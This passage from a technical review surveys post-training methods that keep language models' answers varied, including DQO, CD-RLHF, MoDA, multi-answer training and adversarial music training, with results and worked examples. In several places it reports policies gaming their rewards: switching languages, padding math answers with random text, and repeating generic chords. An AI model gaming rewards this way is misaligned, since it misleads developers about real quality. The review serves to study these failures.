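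Adding the two scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them once Li and colleagues had put both on the same scale (53.2 on AlpacaEval and 5.23 distinct ideas). The main practical advantage of multiplying may be that it doesn't require choosing a weight. Replacing the classifier with a count of unusual word sequences worked less well. On mathematics problems, the policy learned to raise this count by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

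### Scoring the whole group

A reward based on the average distance between answers can be high even when the answers form only two tight clusters. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, showed this by training models to recommend a city for a trip and sampling 100 recommendations from each model. The effective numbers in the table are calculated from their counts.

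| Reward | Most common cities | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 4.6 |

The last row is the paper's own method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). It puts the pairwise embedding similarities of a group of answers in a matrix, L, and calculates the determinant. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for identical ones. In a larger group, two identical answers make the determinant zero, however different the others are. Geometrically, each answer is an arrow whose direction represents its meaning, and the determinant is the square of the volume the arrows span.

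Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the table. An answer's bonus is then the amount by which including it raises the logarithm of the determinant:

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

L<sub>−i</sub> is the table without answer i, and α sets how much variety counts. For example, with α = 1, two identical river metaphors and an unrelated glacier metaphor give a determinant of 6. The determinant is 3 without the glacier and 4 without one of the rivers, so the glacier gets ln(6/3) = ln 2, or 0.69, and each river gets ln(6/4) = ln 1.5, or 0.41.

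Chen and colleagues compared DQO with PPO on Dolly, a set of general instructions, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.64 with PPO and 0.69 with DQO. DQO also raised the average reward-model score from 5.65 to 5.92, and the best score among ten answers from 8.39 to 8.74. The small gain in average quality is uncertain, since they report both 5.92 and 6.56 for what appear to be the same settings. Training with DQO took about 1% longer per step.

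Rewarding variety can easily lower quality. When Chen and colleagues added 0.1 to the diagonal instead of 1, nearly every four-word sequence was distinct, but the average score fell to 3.44. On mathematics with an answer key, the policy learned to give the correct answer and then pad it with random text, which counted as variety, so the researchers used a reward model for mathematics too.

### A bonus for unexpected words

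Sun and colleagues reward variety one token at a time. A small network takes a representation of the text so far and the token the policy chose, and predicts the representation of the resulting text. They add the prediction error as a bonus to the usual reward-model score and KL penalty. The network keeps learning, so continuations the policy often uses become predictable and lose their bonus. The policy gets no bonus for choosing its most probable token.

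They tested this method, CD-RLHF, against ordinary PPO on the Reddit summaries, using four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and ten summaries per post. They report average diversity gains of 6% to 18%, with reward-model scores at least as high as PPO's. These gains are relative to PPO's low diversity, so it is more useful to measure how much of the SFT model's lost diversity CD-RLHF recovered. For Gemma-2B, the score for distinct word sequences fell from 0.40 in the SFT model to 0.21 under PPO, and CD-RLHF raised it to 0.28, recovering 37% of the loss. Across the four models, CD-RLHF recovered 8% to 51% of the lost variety in wording but only 6% to 18% of the lost variety in meaning, as measured by embeddings.

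That difference fits the design, because a bonus for unexpected tokens can reward a new phrase as easily as a new idea. Applying the bonus to every token, instead of only the roughly 20% where the sampled token was not the policy's most likely one, left variety about the same and lowered the reward-model score from 0.95 to 0.88.

### Several answers that know about one another

Rewards for variety can increase it only up to a limit when a model writes each answer independently. If four metaphors are equally likely, four independent answers contain 2.7 different metaphors on average, because some repeat by chance. To exceed that average, the model needs to coordinate its answers.

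One way is to train the model to give several answers in a single output. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to reason about a question and then list three answers. The reward was the number of correct answers in the list, plus a bonus if all three were different. They first tested this on descriptions of patients with several plausible diagnoses.

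| Method | Correct diagnoses in the set | Distinct diagnoses | First diagnosis correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to give one, sampled three times | 62% | 62% | 50% | 1,191 |
| Trained to give one, asked for three | 67% | 99% | 42% | 695 |
| Trained to give three | 79% | 100% | 42% | 677 |

Training the model to give a set of diagnoses improved the set, but its first diagnosis was right less often than a single diagnosis from the ordinary model. The middle row shows that asking for a list was enough to cause this drop. The drop did not occur on short programming problems, where the first program passed 49% of the time after training for sets, compared with 29% for the model trained on single answers.

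In a second version, the model also states a probability for each answer, and the reward falls by the average squared error of these probabilities. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the first two are correct, the reward is 2 − (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3, or 1.69.

All of these rewards came from answer keys or unit tests. A developer could replace the count of correct answers with a judge's scores, but checking that the answers differ would be harder. Comparing names is enough to tell two diagnoses apart, but a similar check would count "time is a river" and "time is a stream" as different even though they express nearly the same idea.

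*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) keeps the outputs separate but tells the model which one it is writing. Its method, MoDA, puts a line such as "You are role 3" before the request. The roles are only numbers, unlike those in MultiRole-R1, which had the model invent people with conflicting opinions. During training, the model answers the same prompt in six roles, and training rewards each answer for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. A near-copy gets almost no reward, so the model can learn to give one kind of answer as role 1 and another as role 2. Without the role line, the model gives its ordinary single answer.

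To keep the roles from being different but bad, MoDA withholds the diversity reward from any answer below a quality threshold. The threshold depends on how a reward model scores five answers from the starting model:

$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar{s})$$

Suppose these score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 5, so an answer scoring 4.5 gets no credit for being unusual. Further penalties discourage answers that are too long, switch languages or mention the role.

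The researchers compared MoDA with DARLING and with DivPO, a preference-pair method, on Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. They measured variety as the average embedding distance between answers to held-out requests from the collection of Jiang and colleagues. For accuracy, they averaged the model's scores on seven tests with answer keys, where it gives a single answer.

| Training | Variety | Accuracy |
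|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.132 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, same training prompts as MoDA | 0.203 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, its original recipe | 0.185 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% |

Both versions of DARLING produced more varied answers than the starting model, which supports the result of Li and colleagues with a different model and measure. MoDA's gain in accuracy may mostly reflect better handling of the multiple-choice format. More than 80% of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests, on which the same starting model already did far better when it could reason first.

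Accuracy on answer-key tests is also weak evidence of whether the varied answers are good. On NoveltyBench, which scores them directly, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47. But training MoDA with written reasoning switched on more than tripled variety on NoveltyBench and lowered quality from 4.90 to 3.39. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, this version's answers had an average distance of 0.909, or a similarity of about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, so some of these answers may have been barely related to the request, although the two studies may have used different embedding models.

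MoDA also adds little variety when the starting model has other strong habits. On the task of proposing a future paper from a set of earlier ones, the variety of outputs from the model without reasoning rose only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

One of the paper's examples shows both more variety and a new kind of repetition. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the starting model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles gave six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

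### Penalising only the loss of good answers

An ordinary KL penalty applies to every change in the policy, including the removal of bad answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional KL penalty that targets changes in the relative proportions of the good answers. The table applies this idea to the earlier policy that wrote a river metaphor 40% of the time, an equally good glacier metaphor 20% of the time and nonsense 40% of the time.

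| Policy | River | Glacier | Nonsense | Ordinary KL | KL among good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense removed | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.51 | 0 |
| River takes over | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The ordinary penalty is almost as large for the harmless change as for the narrowing. A penalty computed only among the good answers is zero for the harmless change and still applies to the narrowing.

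Huang and colleagues identify another reason why the proportions drift. Each training step uses only a sample of answers, and chance imbalances in the sample tend to make the policy less varied, as they do in SFT on small data sets. They prove, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, that such steps lower entropy on average even when they favour no particular answer. Entropy fell even when they penalised every sampled answer equally, which one might expect to help the rare ones.

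The conditional penalty reportedly preserves variety among correct answers and limits reward gains less than an ordinary KL penalty does. The analysis behind this finding centres on pass-or-fail rewards. With an AI judge that scores from 1 to 10, a developer would have to decide which scores count as passing, and the penalty would protect bad answers that the judge wrongly passes. Like the ordinary penalty, it also preserves any imbalance the reference model already has among good answers.

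### An opponent trained on human music

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to add chords to a live melody without knowing what would be played next. No single chord sequence is correct, so learned reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to repeat simple chords that fitted almost any melody, even with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness.

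They added a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in a data set of existing music. If D is the probability it assigns to a sequence being from the data set, the policy earns an extra reward of

$$R_{\text{adv}}=-\ln(1-D)$$

The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest output, so a repeated trick soon becomes a sign that the policy wrote the sequence. Suppose people choose the river metaphor 40% of the time and the glacier metaphor 10%, while the policy chooses them 95% and 1% of the time. A perfect discriminator would give the river a D of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.95), or 0.30, and the glacier 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. The extra rewards are 0.35 and 2.40, so the policy shifts towards the glacier. Once it matches the human proportions, D is 0.5 for everything and the extra reward no longer favours any answer. The other rewards for variety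 push answers apart regardless of how much people's answers vary, while this one would also restrain a policy that varied more than people do.

The discriminator and the policy have to learn at similar speeds. If the discriminator gets too good, it gives every sequence almost no reward, and the policy can't learn which changes help. So after a short warm-up, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator only when the policy's recent extra reward averaged more than 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

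Wu and colleagues tested the system with recorded melodies, with another model playing the melody, and live with 12 expert musicians. They report more varied chords, better harmony and faster adaptation than with reinforcement learning alone, and the musicians felt more in control. Using the method for text would require many human answers to similar requests. The discriminator would also need the request as input, since text can be realistic without answering the question. In the music system, the discriminator received only the chords, and the other rewards measured how well the chords fit the melody.

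### Choosing different pairs, or asking differently

Developers who use DPO can build variety into the preference pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues proposed one way to do this, DivPO, in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). The preferred answer is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the least unusual of the low-scoring ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DivPO kept 4.34 distinct ideas, twice as many as GRPO, but scored 43.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.7 for GRPO.

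*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs but changes how much each one counts. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, it weights each pair's DPO loss by the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, which requires at least three answers per prompt. Chen and colleagues object that average distances can reward two tight clusters, as in the city experiment. That objection seems weaker here, because when the answers are fixed before training, the policy can't raise the weights by changing its own outputs.

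Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in the same paper as typicality bias, needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five metaphors about time with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that always compares time to a river when asked for one metaphor can still produce a varied list, because five river metaphors would be an unlikely response to a request for five metaphors.

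The diagnosis experiment offers indirect evidence for this kind of prompt. When Puri and colleagues asked the model trained on single answers for three diagnoses at once, 99% were distinct, compared with 62% when they sampled answers separately. But the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. Li and colleagues also cite two evaluations in which prompts for variety often lowered quality. The model writes the stated probabilities as text, so they may differ from how often it would give each answer. For long stories, writing five to use one takes much more computation than writing one.

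Prompting and training can be combined. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, giving the untrained model numbered roles had some effect, but the trained version's answers were 77% further apart.

### Who judged the quality?

Most of these methods have been used with learned reward models, which score an answer without written criteria. Strictly speaking, those scores count as AI feedback only if an AI supplied the labels used to train the reward model.

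| Method | Reward for quality in training | Main evidence that quality held |
|---|---|---|
| DARLING | reward model; answer keys for mathematics | GPT-4o and Claude as judges; answer keys |
| DQO | reward model | the same reward model |
| CD-RLHF | reward model | the same reward model; GPT-4 as judge |
| Multi-answer training | answer keys and unit tests | answer keys and unit tests |
| MoDA | reward model | answer keys; benchmark quality scores |
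| Adversarial music training | learned scores for harmony | automatic measures; 12 musicians |

The clearest test with AI labels comes from Sun and colleagues, who also trained on UltraFeedback, a data set of instructions with GPT-4 preference labels. CD-RLHF raised average diversity by 7% to 14% over PPO, while reward-model scores changed by −0.03 to +0.11. For all four models, its answers were still more similar in meaning than those from SFT.

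The main results for DQO and CD-RLHF use the same reward model for training and evaluation, so they can't show whether the policy has learned to exploit that model. Sun and colleagues partly address this for CD-RLHF with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scored out of 10. CD-RLHF scored 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than PPO.

People judged the text methods mostly on variety. Chen and colleagues showed raters answers to 18 prompts, and Sun and colleagues used 25 prompts from each data set. In both studies, raters found the new method's answers more varied than PPO's, but they weren't asked which answers were better. The 12 musicians judged the quality of what they heard while playing with the system.
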